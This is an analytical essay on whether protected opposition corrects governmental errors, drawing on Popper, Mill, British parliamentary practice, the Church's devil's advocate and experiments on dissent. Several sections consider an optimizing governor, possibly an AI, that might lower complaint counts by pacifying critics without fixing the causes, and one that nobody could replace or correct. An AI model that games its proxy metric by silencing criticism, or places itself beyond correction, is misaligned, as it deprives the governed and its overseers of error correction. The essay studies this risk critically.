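# Institutionalized opposition as error correction, and whether an optimizing governor would preserve it

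## Why protected criticism might correct errors

Institutionalized opposition exists when rules protect criticism of those in charge and give it a recognized place by making it someone's job or right. The best-known form is the parliamentary opposition, whose members sit in the legislature and attack the government's record. Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a decision before they make it, or a red team to attack their own plans and find the weak points. Many states also run complaint offices and tribunals where people can bring grievances against officials.

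People usually defend protected criticism as a matter of freedom or fairness, but another defense is that it corrects errors. Governments make mistakes and critics find them, so a government that keeps its critics should do better by its own standards. If that is right, even a ruler who cared nothing for freedom would have a reason to keep an opposition, and so would an artificial intelligence put in charge of a tax office or a country. Skeptics answer that a ruler who has to show good results can often do so more easily by quieting critics than by fixing the problems they complain about.

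### Popper's question

The political version of the accuracy argument owes most to Karl Popper, a philosopher of science who wanted political institutions to share the critical spirit of the natural sciences (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper (1945) criticized Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics. Popper thought the question useless because nobody can dispute answers such as "the best" or "the wisest", but they do not help when the actual ruler is neither. His impression was that rulers have rarely been above average, morally or intellectually, and often below it. He therefore asked instead how people can organize institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

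Popper also objected on logical grounds that any answer to Plato's question of who should rule can undermine itself. If the people should rule, they may vote for a tyrant, and if the wisest should rule, the wisest man may conclude that the best man should rule instead. Popper therefore classified governments by how the ruled can remove them. He called a government a democracy if they can remove it without bloodshed, for example by a general election, and a tyranny if they can remove it only by a successful revolution, which in most cases means not at all. He added that his argument did not depend on these labels.

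Popper kept this claim modest. In *From the archives*, an essay that The Economist later republished, Popper (1988) denied that majority votes are always, or even usually, right. Four decades earlier, he had conceded that a democracy's policies may be no better than those of a benevolent tyrant. On this view, an election is chiefly a way to remove rulers, which limits the damage but is not the same as finding the error.

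Popper's case for small reforms bears on accuracy. He favored what he called piecemeal social engineering, which means changing one institution at a time, such as health insurance, arbitration courts or the schools, to remove an evil that people already suffer from. If such a reform goes wrong, the damage is limited and the correction fairly easy. He called the opposite method, rebuilding a whole society from a blueprint, Utopian. Its practical consequences are hard to calculate, and the sacrifices already made for the blueprint give powerful people a stake in calling it a success. Engineers do design entire factories in advance, which defenders of grand plans cite as a precedent, but Popper replied that they can do so only because they have already made the mistakes, one part and one model at a time.

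Small reforms help only if the reformer learns when they fail. Popper argued that this is difficult under authoritarian rule, which discourages criticism. Even a benevolent dictator will not easily hear complaints about a measure, and without them can hardly find out whether it did any good. In Popper's view the Utopian planner is worse off, because rebuilding a society inconveniences a great many people for a long time. The planner has to ignore many of their complaints, and in suppressing the unreasonable ones will suppress reasonable ones too.

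### Hearing a view one thinks false

Popper's dictator misses complaints that he would have liked to hear. A harder case is a ruler who has heard the complaint and is sure that it is mistaken. John Stuart Mill addressed this case in 1859, in the second chapter of *On Liberty*. He argued that if the authorities silence an opinion that is true, they lose the chance to correct an error. When they are certain that it is false and decide the matter for everyone else, they assume that they are infallible. If the opinion is in fact false, silencing it still deprives them of the livelier understanding of the truth that comes from having to defend it.

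Mill distinguished two ways of treating a belief as true. One can rely on it because everyone has had the chance to refute it and nobody has, or one can assume it is true in order to prevent its refutation, which removes the reason for relying on it. He was answering the objection that governments may suppress opinions they believe harmful, since they already levy taxes and fight wars on fallible beliefs and nobody asks them to stop because they might be wrong. He also rejected suppressing an opinion as harmful while leaving its truth aside, because whether an opinion does harm is itself open to dispute. The same point applies to a ruler who tolerates criticism in general but shuts down whatever gets in the way of a good policy, because somebody has to judge that the policy is good and that the criticism gets in its way, and those judgments are also open to dispute.

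On this account, intelligence is no substitute for criticism. Mill's example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the best and most enlightened man of his time, but who still persecuted the Christians. Mill argued that human judgment is worth something only because people can correct their mistakes, and that they need discussion as well as experience to do so, because few facts are clear without interpretation. A bad harvest after a land reform, for example, may be due to the reform or to the weather, and someone has to make the case for each explanation.

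Mill also cared who makes the criticism. "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote, and he wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will defend them as well as they can. Such criticism, from someone who holds the view, is authentic dissent. Where no real opponents exist, Mill would settle for assigned dissent, which is criticism from someone told to play the critic. He mentioned the devil's advocate, whom the Catholic Church heard before it declared anyone a saint.

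Mill did not apply this reasoning to mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He also wrote about what "a being with human faculties" needs to be sure of anything, so his reasoning does not by itself settle whether a machine would need opponents.

### What a critic can do

A ruler can also learn of a failure when people leave, even if no one argues. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and distinguished it from voice, the attempt to change things by complaining. A customer who finds the bread stale can switch bakeries (exit) or tell the baker (voice). The baker learns from falling sales that something is wrong, but not what it is. A customer who complains can explain the problem, but this takes time and may lose some goodwill. The customer's own benefit is often too small to justify the trouble, since everyone else who buys there gets the better bread too. Hirschman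 thought that easy exit weakens voice, because the most annoyed people leave first. His critics objected that people can complain while they leave.

Few people can switch to another tax office or another country. When people can't leave, they must rely almost entirely on speaking up to get failings corrected. This can be dangerous as well as tiresome, since officials who dislike hearing about their failings can often punish the person who points them out. Rules that protect critics make speaking up less risky.

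Voice can supply information, force a reply, or replace the ruler, and an institution may allow one of these without the others. For example, a town council might retime its traffic lights to get cars through the center faster. A resident who reports that the line at the hospital junction has doubled supplies information. An opposition councilor who can put the junction on the agenda and make the head of transport answer in public forces a reply. Voters who throw the council out at the next election replace the ruler. Scholars of accountability make much the same division. The *Introduction* to a Cambridge University Press volume describes an official who must explain and justify conduct to a forum, a debate that may follow, and, in a definition quoted from the political scientist Johan Olsen, a capacity to sanction conduct that falls short.

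The accuracy argument does not support all three functions equally. Information is plainly useful to the council, though a camera at the junction might supply it more easily than an angry resident. An obligation to reply is less comfortable, but unlike a camera, it makes the head of transport give reasons that other people can criticize. It is much less clear why a council that wanted only to run the traffic well would accept the risk of dismissal. It would have to believe that its rivals might do the job better, or that it would stop listening without the threat. Popper built his whole theory on dismissal, yet someone could fully accept the case for information and still reject elections.

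### Whether voters and parties can judge

The main objection to Popper is that the voters who dismiss governments are poor judges of error. *Blind Retrospection* (Achen and Bartels, 2004) reported that voters regularly punish governments for droughts, floods and shark attacks. In Princeton University's *Achen challenges popular conceptions of American democracy* (2016), Christopher Achen had no doubt that shark attacks had cost President Woodrow Wilson votes. Other political scientists have since challenged the shark finding, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. Achen and Bartels's later book also argues, according to History News Network's *Review of “Democracy for Realists” by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels*, that voters think the economy is better than it is when their own party holds the White House, and worse when the other party does.

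Parties seem no better at correcting errors. Achen thinks ideas flow down from parties to voters, who already have their loyalties. If so, an opposition party tells the public which errors to notice more than it passes on errors the public has already noticed. It also benefits from a government's apparent failures, whether or not they are real. Popper described parties as typically instruments of personal advancement and of power.

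Popper replied by asking less of voters. He quoted Pericles, the Athenian statesman, as saying that only a few people can originate a policy but everyone can judge it. Popper admitted that we often misjudge, but he thought people who have lived under a government and felt the effects of its actions are at least partly qualified to judge it. They only have to say afterwards whether the rulers should go, without predicting what a policy will do or designing a better one. To do that, they must know whom to blame. He therefore disliked proportional representation, because it tends to produce coalitions in which every partner can blame the others. He wanted voters to judge a single responsible government on election day, with an opposition on hand to criticize its record and explain what it should have done.

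Popper's reply defends his case against tyranny better than it defends the claim that opposition makes government more accurate. A rough judgment is probably enough to remove a government that has brought on a famine or lost a war. Achen and Bartels themselves observed that voters more often hold a government responsible for disaster relief, which it controls, than for the disaster itself. But if rainfall strongly affects votes, elections remove good and bad governments alike, and a defeated party learns little about what it did wrong.

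### Errors of means and errors of ends

So far "error" has covered two different things. An error of means occurs when a policy fails to achieve its objective, as when the council retimed the lights to shorten car journeys and journeys got longer. An error of ends occurs when the objective itself is wrong. Suppose the new timing had shortened journeys, but children could no longer cross the road to school. The scheme would be a success by the council's own measure, but parents might protest that the council should not have put fast traffic first. If they were right, the council would have made an error of ends.

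A council that wants faster traffic has good reason to welcome the resident's report about the line at the hospital, but not the parents' complaint, which would make journeys slower if it succeeded. The accuracy argument is therefore strongest for errors of means. It works for errors of ends only if the ruler is unsure of the objective and wants to get it right.

There may be good reasons to be unsure what goal a government should pursue. Popper held that no rational method exists for fixing a society's ultimate aim, and he expected planners who disagreed about it to end up using force. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that no established science can supply the goal that a computer system governing a society should optimize. Mökander and Schroeder (2024) are more hopeful in *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the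 public sector*. They argue that a machine that optimizes policy needs an explicit, formal goal, which the public can debate once officials have written it down. This is an advantage over a council that never fully states its aims, but it lasts only as long as the debate can still change the goal.

### Two predictions about an optimizing governor

An optimizing governor is a ruler, an administration or an AI that chooses policies to score as high as possible on a stated objective. Mökander and Schroeder imagine one in a thought experiment, in which AI systems adjust tax policy to reduce economic inequality, and conclude that such a system is possible. A local official whose superiors base promotions on points is in much the same position.

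The score is usually based on a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Nobody can directly measure how well the streets serve a town, so the council might count complaints about them. The council can lower the count by repairing the junction, which is redress because it removes the cause of the complaints. It can also lower the count by replacing its telephone line with a long form, which is pacification because people express less discontent but its cause remains.

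If the accuracy argument is right, an optimizing governor will keep its critics. It does worse at its objective whenever it acts on a false belief, and critics know things it does not. If it silenced them, it would be like Popper's dictator, unable to tell whether its measures work. A theorem about the value of information (how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before acting) makes this prediction precise. A more capable governor can make better use of what critics tell it.

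The opposing prediction is that the governor will pacify its critics. If complaints lower its score, or if critics can persuade voters or superiors to lower it, its objective gives it a reason to quiet them. A nine-page form that deters complaints about a road junction costs less than building a new junction. A more able governor would make the problem worse, because it would find cheaper and less visible ways to keep people quiet.

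Both predictions are compatible with a governor who wants to know what is going wrong. A governor who aims to pacify critics may still read every letter carefully to learn whom to quiet. Evidence that a ruler collects complaints therefore favors neither prediction. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of what the ruler does about the cause of a complaint and what happens to the person who made it.

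## The parliamentary opposition in Britain

Britain pays the Leader of the Opposition to challenge the government and try to replace it. The leader usually heads the second-largest party in the House of Commons, which is formally called His Majesty's Loyal Opposition. A loyal opposition opposes the government of the day but accepts the constitution, and it is ready to govern if the government falls.

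### From a joke to a salary

In the eighteenth century ministers were the king's servants, and anyone who organized against them risked looking disloyal to the king. The phrase "his majesty's opposition", which distinguished opposing the ministers from opposing the king, began as a joke in April 1826. Ministers had proposed to split two posts that William Huskisson held together, President of the Board of Trade and Treasurer of the Navy. John Cam Hobhouse, an opposition MP, objected to paying a second man, who would also give the government another vote in the Commons. He said that people called such objections hard on ministers, but he thought it was harder on "his majesty's opposition" to have to make them. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, notes a laugh. George Tierney, also in opposition, took the phrase more seriously. He told the House that the opposition really was a branch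 of the king's government, because ministers had lately adopted so many of its policies.

The same debate shows how criticism worked in practice. Tierney, a former Treasurer of the Navy, had told MPs that the job took him an hour a day even in wartime. George Canning, the Foreign Secretary, had to explain what the second man would do with the rest of his time, and said he would help with the government's general business in Parliament. Ministers won the vote by 87 to 76, but Canning thought the majority too small to go on with and dropped the plan, which saved the country £2,500 a year.

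More than a century later, in 1937, Parliament gave the Leader of the Opposition a salary, which the Institute for Government identifies as the first statutory recognition of the post. Australia had been paying its opposition leader since 1920, according to Prasser (2017). Since 1975, British opposition parties have also received public money for their parliamentary work. This Short Money, named after Edward Short, the minister who introduced it, pays for researchers and advisers. It slightly offsets the government's advantage of having the civil service to consult.

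Opposition parties also choose the subject of debate in Parliament on twenty days in each session. They usually cannot force the government to act, but a minister has to answer them. An opposition MP also chairs the Public Accounts Committee, which examines how departments have spent their money, so the governing party does not lead the scrutiny of its own spending.

Preventing and correcting mistakes is only one reason for such privileges. Bulmer (2021) argues in *Opposition and Legislative Minorities*, a guide to constitutional design, that an effective opposition helps a government avoid mistakes or correct them quickly. But Bulmer also describes the salary and public platform as consolation prizes, which make defeat easier to accept and may keep the losers from boycotting parliament.

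### How critics correct a bill

Much of the opposition's daily work is proposing amendments, or changes to the wording of a bill. In *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, Russell, Gover and colleagues traced how one amendment came about. The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Bill of 2005–07 made organizations liable to prosecution when their failures killed someone, but the government's version did not cover deaths in police cells or other custody.

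Members of the governing party were among the first to object. Two Labour MPs who chaired select committees, the cross-party groups that investigate policy, proposed extending the bill to deaths in custody. A human rights committee of both Houses also helped start the campaign.

A flaw like this usually emerges at the committee stage, when members go through a bill clause by clause. They need an amendment to start each discussion, so an opposition spokesperson will often propose one without wanting it to pass. Some admitted to Russell and colleagues that their amendments would have made nonsense of the bill. Such "probing" amendments are meant to make the minister explain what a clause is for. If the explanation is poor, everyone in the room learns where the bill is weak. The sponsor then typically withdraws the amendment, often after the minister has promised to reconsider.

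If the minister does not think again, the critics can return at a later stage with a firmer proposal and more allies. Their best chance is in the House of Lords, where no party has had a majority since a reform removed most hereditary peers in 1999. Ministers lose there if the opposition parties vote together with enough crossbenchers, the members who belong to no party. David Ramsbotham, a crossbencher and former chief inspector of prisons, led an alliance with the opposition parties on deaths in custody. The Commons can override the Lords as a last resort, but the two Houses usually negotiate. In this case, the government gave way.

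Ministers who concede a change prefer to propose the final wording themselves. This lets them check the drafting, consult other departments and deny the opposition a visible victory.

Ministers almost certainly knew already that people die in prison, so Ramsbotham's alliance probably influenced them by adding the risk of defeat. Argument probably played a larger part in another change to the same bill. Conservative members of the Commons proposed removing an exemption for public authorities with a duty of care toward children. They had no realistic chance of winning a vote, because the government had a majority and none of its own MPs helped them, but they still got the change.

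### Counting amendments

The bill was one of twelve that Russell and colleagues studied, seven from the Labour government and five from the coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats that replaced it in 2010. Members proposed 4,361 amendments to these bills. The opposition looks useless if we only count how many succeeded. Parliament agreed to 839 of the 886 amendments that ministers proposed. It agreed to 125 of the 3,475 that everyone else proposed and later overturned 99 of those, leaving 26.

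This count credits ministers with every concession they introduced in their own name. Russell and colleagues therefore grouped amendments that had a similar effect at different stages into 2,050 "strands" and looked at who had started each one. They also interviewed more than 120 people who had worked on the bills. Under Labour, 208 strands contributed to a change of policy. Of these, 107 had started outside the government, including 79 started by the two main opposition parties.

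Over the whole period, the main opposition parties' spokespeople started 1,116 strands on their own, and about one in eight led to some change. A single bill contributed heavily to the later figures. Ministers had listed 150 public bodies for possible abolition, and they settled 70 strands at once by deleting the list.

These figures measure influence, but a changed bill is not necessarily a better one, and nobody assessed the quality of the twelve bills before and after the changes. The count also misses faults that ministers removed in advance because they expected opposition. Before introducing a bill, departments have to write a "handling strategy" that identifies what Parliament is likely to attack and how they will deal with it. This might lead officials to fix a weak clause, or it might only help them get the clause past its critics.

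The government seems much more willing to listen when it could lose a vote. Of the 139 successful strands that opposition spokespeople started, only 20 stayed in the Commons and had no support from the government's own MPs, while 105 involved the Lords. One former minister told the researchers that you would be "barmy" to ignore your own side's MPs, but that when the opposition objects you can "just plough on". Fear of defeat may not fully explain the pattern, because the Lords is also less confrontational and has more independent experts. Still, a governor that copied the British committee stage but left out the votes would probably change its mind less often.

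### Opposition for advantage

Many opposition amendments serve purposes other than improving a bill. Opposition politicians told Russell and colleagues that they used amendments to probe for information, advertise their own policies, embarrass ministers, or time an important debate for when journalists were still listening. Neil Kinnock, the longest-serving opposition leader of the twentieth century, wrote that the only test of a good opposition is whether it stops being in opposition.

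A party with that aim has reason to choose its criticisms by whether they win votes, which can mean ignoring real faults and pressing imaginary ones. One spokesperson recalled using the debate on a "pretty dull" bill to talk about the economy. An opposition may even gain by withholding a warning that a critic who cared only about accuracy would give. Bulmer observes that it may give the government enough scope to make mistakes and then hold it responsible for them.

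Insincere criticism can still be right. The quality of a minister's answer to a probing amendment does not depend on the questioner's motives. A party that wants to damage the government also has reason to look for real mistakes, because ministers can answer a false charge more easily. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian writer on the constitution, similarly observed in a passage Nethercote quotes that the opposition is free to choose its point of attack and seldom chooses a case in which the department seems to be right. Ambition also gives an opposition a reason to keep criticizing, while someone told to play the critic may have no reason to continue once the meeting is over.

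British oppositions do not vote against every government bill. PoliticsHome, a political news site, reported that in the parliament elected in 1997, the Conservatives voted against 41 percent of government bills at second or third reading, when MPs vote on a bill as a whole. The figure fell to 32 percent in the next parliament and 20 percent in the one after that.

The defense works only where others can tell a real fault from an invented one. Achen and Bartels argued that voters often cannot. Members of Parliament can roughly test a claimed fault by seeing who else will sign the amendment. An opposition member of the Lords told Russell and colleagues that proposing an amendment in your name alone partly signals that you are not serious. Under Labour, 20 percent of non-government strands with cross-party support led to change, compared with 7 percent of those backed by a single party. Under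 the coalition, the figures were 33 and 20 percent. Allies bring votes as well as credibility, so the gap does not prove that ministers were responding to better arguments. But a second party has less to gain from the first party's stunt, so its signature is some evidence that the fault is real.

### A critic who can become the government

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends loyal opposition on grounds that do not depend on how many errors it corrects. He starts from what he calls the circumstances of politics, in which people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. Latham-Gambi (2020) explains in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics* that Waldron infers from this that citizens should set aside their own views about justice when they settle how to make decisions and how to treat opponents. Choosing whichever procedure gives the right answers would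 beg the question, because people disagree about which answers are right. Waldron thinks these circumstances call for certain political virtues, including loyal opposition.

Tolerating critics is not enough for this purpose. The New School News (2011), announcing a lecture by Waldron, described loyal opposition as an idea that makes organized dissent an official part of government. Latham-Gambi adds that even a fair procedure can fall short. For example, drawing lots would treat everyone equally, but the citizens would not be governing themselves.

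Waldron's argument would hold even if oppositions were proven to correct very little. But it gives an optimizing governor less reason to keep an opposition than the error-correction argument does, because such a governor already has an objective and can pursue it without asking whether the people it governs would have chosen that objective.

In *Loyal opposition and the political constitution*, the constitutional scholar Grégoire Webber (2016) argues that government and opposition depend on an agreement in which the opposition accepts that the government may govern for now, and the government accepts that its critics may replace it. He thinks the pursuit of office gives the opposition's criticism direction and makes it easier, but also complicates it. The mixed motives that trouble skeptics are therefore part of the arrangement.

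Governments have a selfish reason to keep their side of this agreement. The Parliament of Australia's *The (official) Opposition* points out that every opposition can realistically hope to govern, and every government knows it will probably be in opposition again, so a minister who weakens the opposition's rights may soon need them. This reason is much weaker where one party expects to stay in power. Bulmer cites Nigeria's 1960 constitution, which did not formally recognize an opposition, and says majority parties in such cases have sometimes refused to accept the opposition's role.

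### Whether replacing a government helps

If the power to replace governments corrects errors, countries should do better after using it. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot test this, because people tend to vote governments out in bad times, and bad times often pass by themselves.

Marx, Pons and Rollet (2024), in *Electoral Turnovers*, addressed this problem by comparing close elections. A government that loses by one point was probably in much the same position before the election as one that wins by one point, so a later difference between their countries probably comes from the result. They collected 2,488 national elections held between 1946 and 2018. For each outcome, such as inflation, they took the average over the four years after the election and subtracted the value in the year before it. They then fitted one line to the elections that incumbents won and another to those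 they lost, and measured the gap between the lines at a tie. Their main estimate uses about 860 elections with margins of up to 14.4 percentage points.

An index of national performance, combining the economy, human development and the quality of democracy, rose by 0.28 standard deviations more when the incumbent lost than when the incumbent won. Most of the economic gain came from lower inflation and more trade. The effect on growth in income per person was close to zero, and the gain in human development was not statistically significant. Experts may rate a country as more democratic simply because its government has just lost an election, but the overall result held when Marx and colleagues left democracy out of the index.

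The evidence is weaker for systems like Britain's. The gain from replacing the incumbent was 0.22 standard deviations in parliamentary elections, and only marginally significant, compared with 0.37 in presidential elections. Replacement also seemed to matter more where courts and legislatures did little to restrain the government. The differences between groups were generally too uncertain to support firm conclusions, but they would make sense if everyday scrutiny and the power to dismiss a government can partly substitute for each other.

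These results weaken the objection that voters are poor judges. Luck may decide a very close election, yet countries where the challenger narrowly won did better on average. Replacing a government may therefore help even when voters have not correctly identified the worse government.

It is less clear that the gains come from corrected errors. Marx and colleagues think that new leaders have more to prove, and they found that perceived corruption fell and policy changed after a turnover. They found little evidence that the challengers were more capable. A government that barely wins re-election may also expect to lose next time and stop trying, which would make its challenger look better by comparison. The gains tended to be larger when the last turnover was more recent, whereas one would expect the opposite if governments simply accumulated mistakes with age. The study also doesn't measure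 what any opposition said.

### A governor that nobody can replace

*Opposition* (2025), a chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of Constitutional Theory*, distinguishes opposition to particular measures from opposition to the people in power. Only the first can flourish without any prospect of a change of government. A monarch or an AI system that governed indefinitely could still publish its plans, pay people to attack them and answer every objection in public.

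An optimizing governor would have less reason than ministers to act on what it heard from an opposition. The House of Lords could not defeat it over deaths in custody, and no election would replace it with a newcomer who had something to prove. It would never expect to need the rights of an opposition itself, so it would lack the selfish reason ministers have for protecting them.

Critics who could never take office would also have less reason to learn how a department works or to propose anything they could carry out. Senior opposition politicians form a shadow cabinet, in which each follows one minister's department, partly because they may soon have to run it. They also have to be careful what they promise. In another passage that Nethercote quotes, Bagehot compared an opposition coming into power to a speculative merchant whose bills fall due, because its supporters remember what it said.

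Above all, nobody could correct an error in the governor itself. If it misjudged evidence or pursued the wrong objective, people could still complain about each resulting measure, but the same governor would judge their complaints.

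## The Church's devil's advocate and experiments on assigned dissent

British opposition parties attack the government partly because they want to replace it. Many decisions have no opponent with such a motive. When Catholics ask the pope to declare someone a saint, nearly everyone who works on the request admires the candidate, and nobody gains office if it fails. For centuries the Church therefore assigned one of its own officials to argue against each candidate. His title was Promoter of the Faith, but most people know him as the devil's advocate.

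### The Promoter of the Faith

Pope Sixtus V founded the Congregation of Rites, the department in Rome that handled saints' cases, in January 1588. Burtsell (1907), in *Advocatus Diaboli*, gives the year as 1587, and reference works often date the office of devil's advocate to that year. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith*, identifies Antonio Cerri, whom Pope Urban VIII appointed in 1631, as the first permanent promoter of the faith, the devil's advocate's formal title. In 1642 Urban also required the promoter to put his objections in writing.

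The job of devil's advocate grew out of the Church prosecutor's, and one man usually held both posts until 1708. Some churchmen thought it unseemly for the official who punished crimes to also examine future saints. Pope Clement XI began to separate the posts when he appointed Prospero Lambertini as devil's advocate. Lambertini spent twenty years in the role and wrote the standard work on canonization, the process of declaring saints. Arguing against candidates for sainthood did not stop him from becoming Pope Benedict XIV in 1740.

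According to Burtsell, the promoter had to prepare every possible argument against a candidate, even those that seemed slight. Noval, an expert on church law whom Gray quotes, thought a promoter could admit facts that the evidence clearly established. But Noval wanted him to raise small difficulties on the main questions, because a difficulty that looks slight at first often turns out to be serious.

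The 1907 Catholic Encyclopedia, republished by New Advent, describes how a case proceeded. The local bishop took evidence about the candidate's holiness and miracles, collected the candidate's writings, and checked that nobody was already honoring the candidate as a saint without permission. The papers then went to Rome, where a lawyer for the supporters set out the case. The promoter sent his objections, the lawyer answered them, and the cardinals received a printed file forty days before they met. If they and the pope agreed to continue, bishops took a second round of evidence under the pope's authority.

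The most important question was whether the candidate had practiced the Christian virtues to a heroic degree. The Congregation discussed it at three meetings, and the case could move from one to the next only if a majority of the expert advisers decided that the supporters had satisfactorily answered the promoter's objections. The alleged miracles then went through the same three meetings. A candidate who passed was beatified, which allowed Catholics in certain places to venerate that person. Becoming a saint of the whole Church required further miracles.

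The promoter also influenced what evidence the Congregation saw. Gray explains that under the 1917 Code of Canon Law, the promoter drafted the questions for witnesses in the second round, and the candidate's representative was not allowed to know them. A session was invalid unless at least one of the promoter's deputies attended. He could also ask the judges to hear witnesses whom the supporters had not proposed.

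A promoter could therefore supply information and force a reply, two of the three things that critics do for an institution, but he could not replace the pope. Unlike an opposition member at the committee stage of a British bill, he could delay a case without allies or votes, because it could not advance until people other than its supporters and the promoter himself found the answers to his objections good enough.

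Molinari, in the encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*, reports that supporters abandoned several promising causes because they could not answer the promoter's objections, and that the objections forced supporters of successful candidates to examine those candidates more thoroughly. Molinari gives no count of the abandoned causes, and an abandoned cause does not prove that the candidate was unworthy, since the evidence may have been lost.

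### What John Paul II changed

John Paul II (1983), in *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, rewrote the procedure. He explained that bishops had often asked for a simpler process, and that the department needed to suit the work of experts, especially historians. He kept the Promoter of the Faith but gave him a different job, although Barro and McCleary (2017), in *Protestant Competition is Good for Saints*, write that he eliminated the devil's advocate. The promoter now chairs the meeting of theologians who assess a case, votes with them and writes the report. Officials called relators study each candidate and prepare the file with a collaborator from outside the department.

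Gray describes this as a move from opponent to judge. A promoter who may vote for a candidate can't also be the person who opposes every candidate. The relator now has part of the old role, since he has to point out problems, but he is also supposed to produce an impartial account. Neither the theologians' meeting nor the later meeting of cardinals and bishops includes anyone whose specific duty is to argue against the candidate. If all the experts approve, the cardinals may hear only favorable opinions.

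Some opposition survives at the local level. An official called the promoter of justice usually drafts the questions for witnesses and can request witnesses likely to speak against the candidate. Gray thinks the Church gained from the historians and doctors it brought in, and he does not want to return to the formalities of 1917. He would prefer to give particular officials in Rome an explicit duty to object.

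### Why the number of saints does not settle the matter

John Paul II canonized 482 people, according to the Pew Research Center, compared with about 300 in the previous six centuries. These totals are hard to interpret because popes often canonize martyrs in large groups. In 2013, shortly after he took office, Pope Francis canonized as a group 813 people killed in the Italian city of Otranto. Barro and McCleary leave out martyrs and still find a clear, though smaller, increase under John Paul II.

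| Popes | Period | Saints, excluding martyrs | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pius XI to John Paul I | 1922–1978 | 80 | 1.4 |
| John Paul II | 1978–2005 | 80 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI | 2005–2013 | 42 | 5.3 |
| Francis | 2013–2016 | 33 | 8.7 |

It is hard to tell whether the Church made more mistakes once it no longer had an official opponent, because John Paul II changed several other things at about the same time. Before 1983, a candidate who was not a martyr needed at least two miracles for beatification and two more for canonization. Now one is required for each. The wait after death before supporters could seek beatification fell from fifty years to five. John Paul II was also unusually keen on saints. Barro and McCleary found that he beatified seven times as many people as earlier popes, even after allowing for the number of Catholics and other factors. This left his successors with a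 long queue of beatified people waiting for canonization, which stood at 399 when Francis took office, compared with 105 when John Paul II did.

The figures also don't divide neatly at 1983, because Barro and McCleary count saints by pope and John Paul II took office in 1978. More basically, nobody has a separate list of true saints to compare with the Church's choices. Most Catholic theologians hold that the pope cannot err when he canonizes someone, so the Church has no count of errors. The increase might mean that the old procedure had kept out worthy people, since an official who argues only against candidates may cause wrongful rejections while helping to prevent wrongful approvals.

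### Experiments with appointed critics

Psychologists can avoid some of these problems by giving similar people the same task with and without a critic. They have also tested whether it matters that the critic is playing a part.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published two such experiments in 2001. In one, they compared authentic dissent, a devil's advocate and no dissent. The devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held. Unlike authentic dissent, it did not lead them to consider the question from several sides.

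Participants in that experiment did not know what the advocate really thought, which might have explained the weak effect. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one advocate agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but did not know the third's views. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of solutions participants produced. The authentic dissenter did better than all three advocates.

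The advocate who believed the assigned position still did less well than the authentic dissenter. This suggests that assigning criticism weakens it even when the advocate is sincere, perhaps because listeners can attribute the criticism to the role. They may also see less courage in someone who has permission to disagree.

People who have made a provisional choice tend to ask for information that supports it. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) studied this bias in 201 employees and managers, who worked in groups of three. Some groups began in agreement, while others had a minority who preferred a different option. The researchers asked some groups of each kind to use a devil's advocate, then looked at what further information the groups wanted. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than the devil's advocate did.

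Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that had to decide whether to stick with a losing choice. They too found that real disagreement did more than an appointed critic to make the groups reconsider.

Other research is more favorable to the technique. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that devil's advocates improve decisions. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) accepts that finding but questions whether disagreement explains it. A devil's advocate adds structure to a discussion as well as disagreement, so the improvement might come from the structure.

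These results are compatible, because an appointed critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. Many of the studies that favored appointed critics did not include an authentic dissenter, while Nemeth's did. The measures also differed, since Nemeth and colleagues looked at people's thoughts and proposed solutions, while Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey looked at what groups wanted to read. As Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out, a livelier or more creative discussion does not always produce a better decision.

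### Facts that only one person knows

To find out whether dissent improves decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer. Psychologists often use a hidden profile, in which the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option but no member does. Suppose three people must hire one of two candidates. All three know the same two strengths of candidate B. Candidate A has three strengths, each known to a different member. So everyone starts out preferring B, by two strengths to one. If they share what they know, they will discover that A is better, by three to two.

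Groups are bad at combining facts that are split among their members. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18 percent did when the facts were split up. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, this happens partly because groups often compare preferences and settle on the most popular option before anyone has gone through the evidence. When groups do discuss the evidence, they spend more time on facts that everyone already knows, because more people can mention them. Members also tend to bring up facts that support their own choice.

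Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but it did not. Groups that received information meant to divide them found the right answer 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those whose information pointed to the same wrong answer. In a later experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues (2002), by contrast, half the groups in which all three members disagreed chose correctly, compared with none of those that began in agreement. But there were only three options, so one member of every fully divided group must have preferred the right one from the start, which may be why those groups did better.

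Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this problem by adding a fourth option. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with one best candidate and three worse ones that were equally attractive, so the members could each prefer a different candidate and all be wrong. Groups that began by agreeing on a worse candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began divided did significantly better, even when nobody had preferred the best candidate, and better still when somebody had. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

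Most of the improvement came from more intense discussion, and some came from less biased discussion. This experiment supports a more practical version of Mill's case for hearing false opinions. Two people who are both wrong may, while arguing, mention the facts that show a third option is better.

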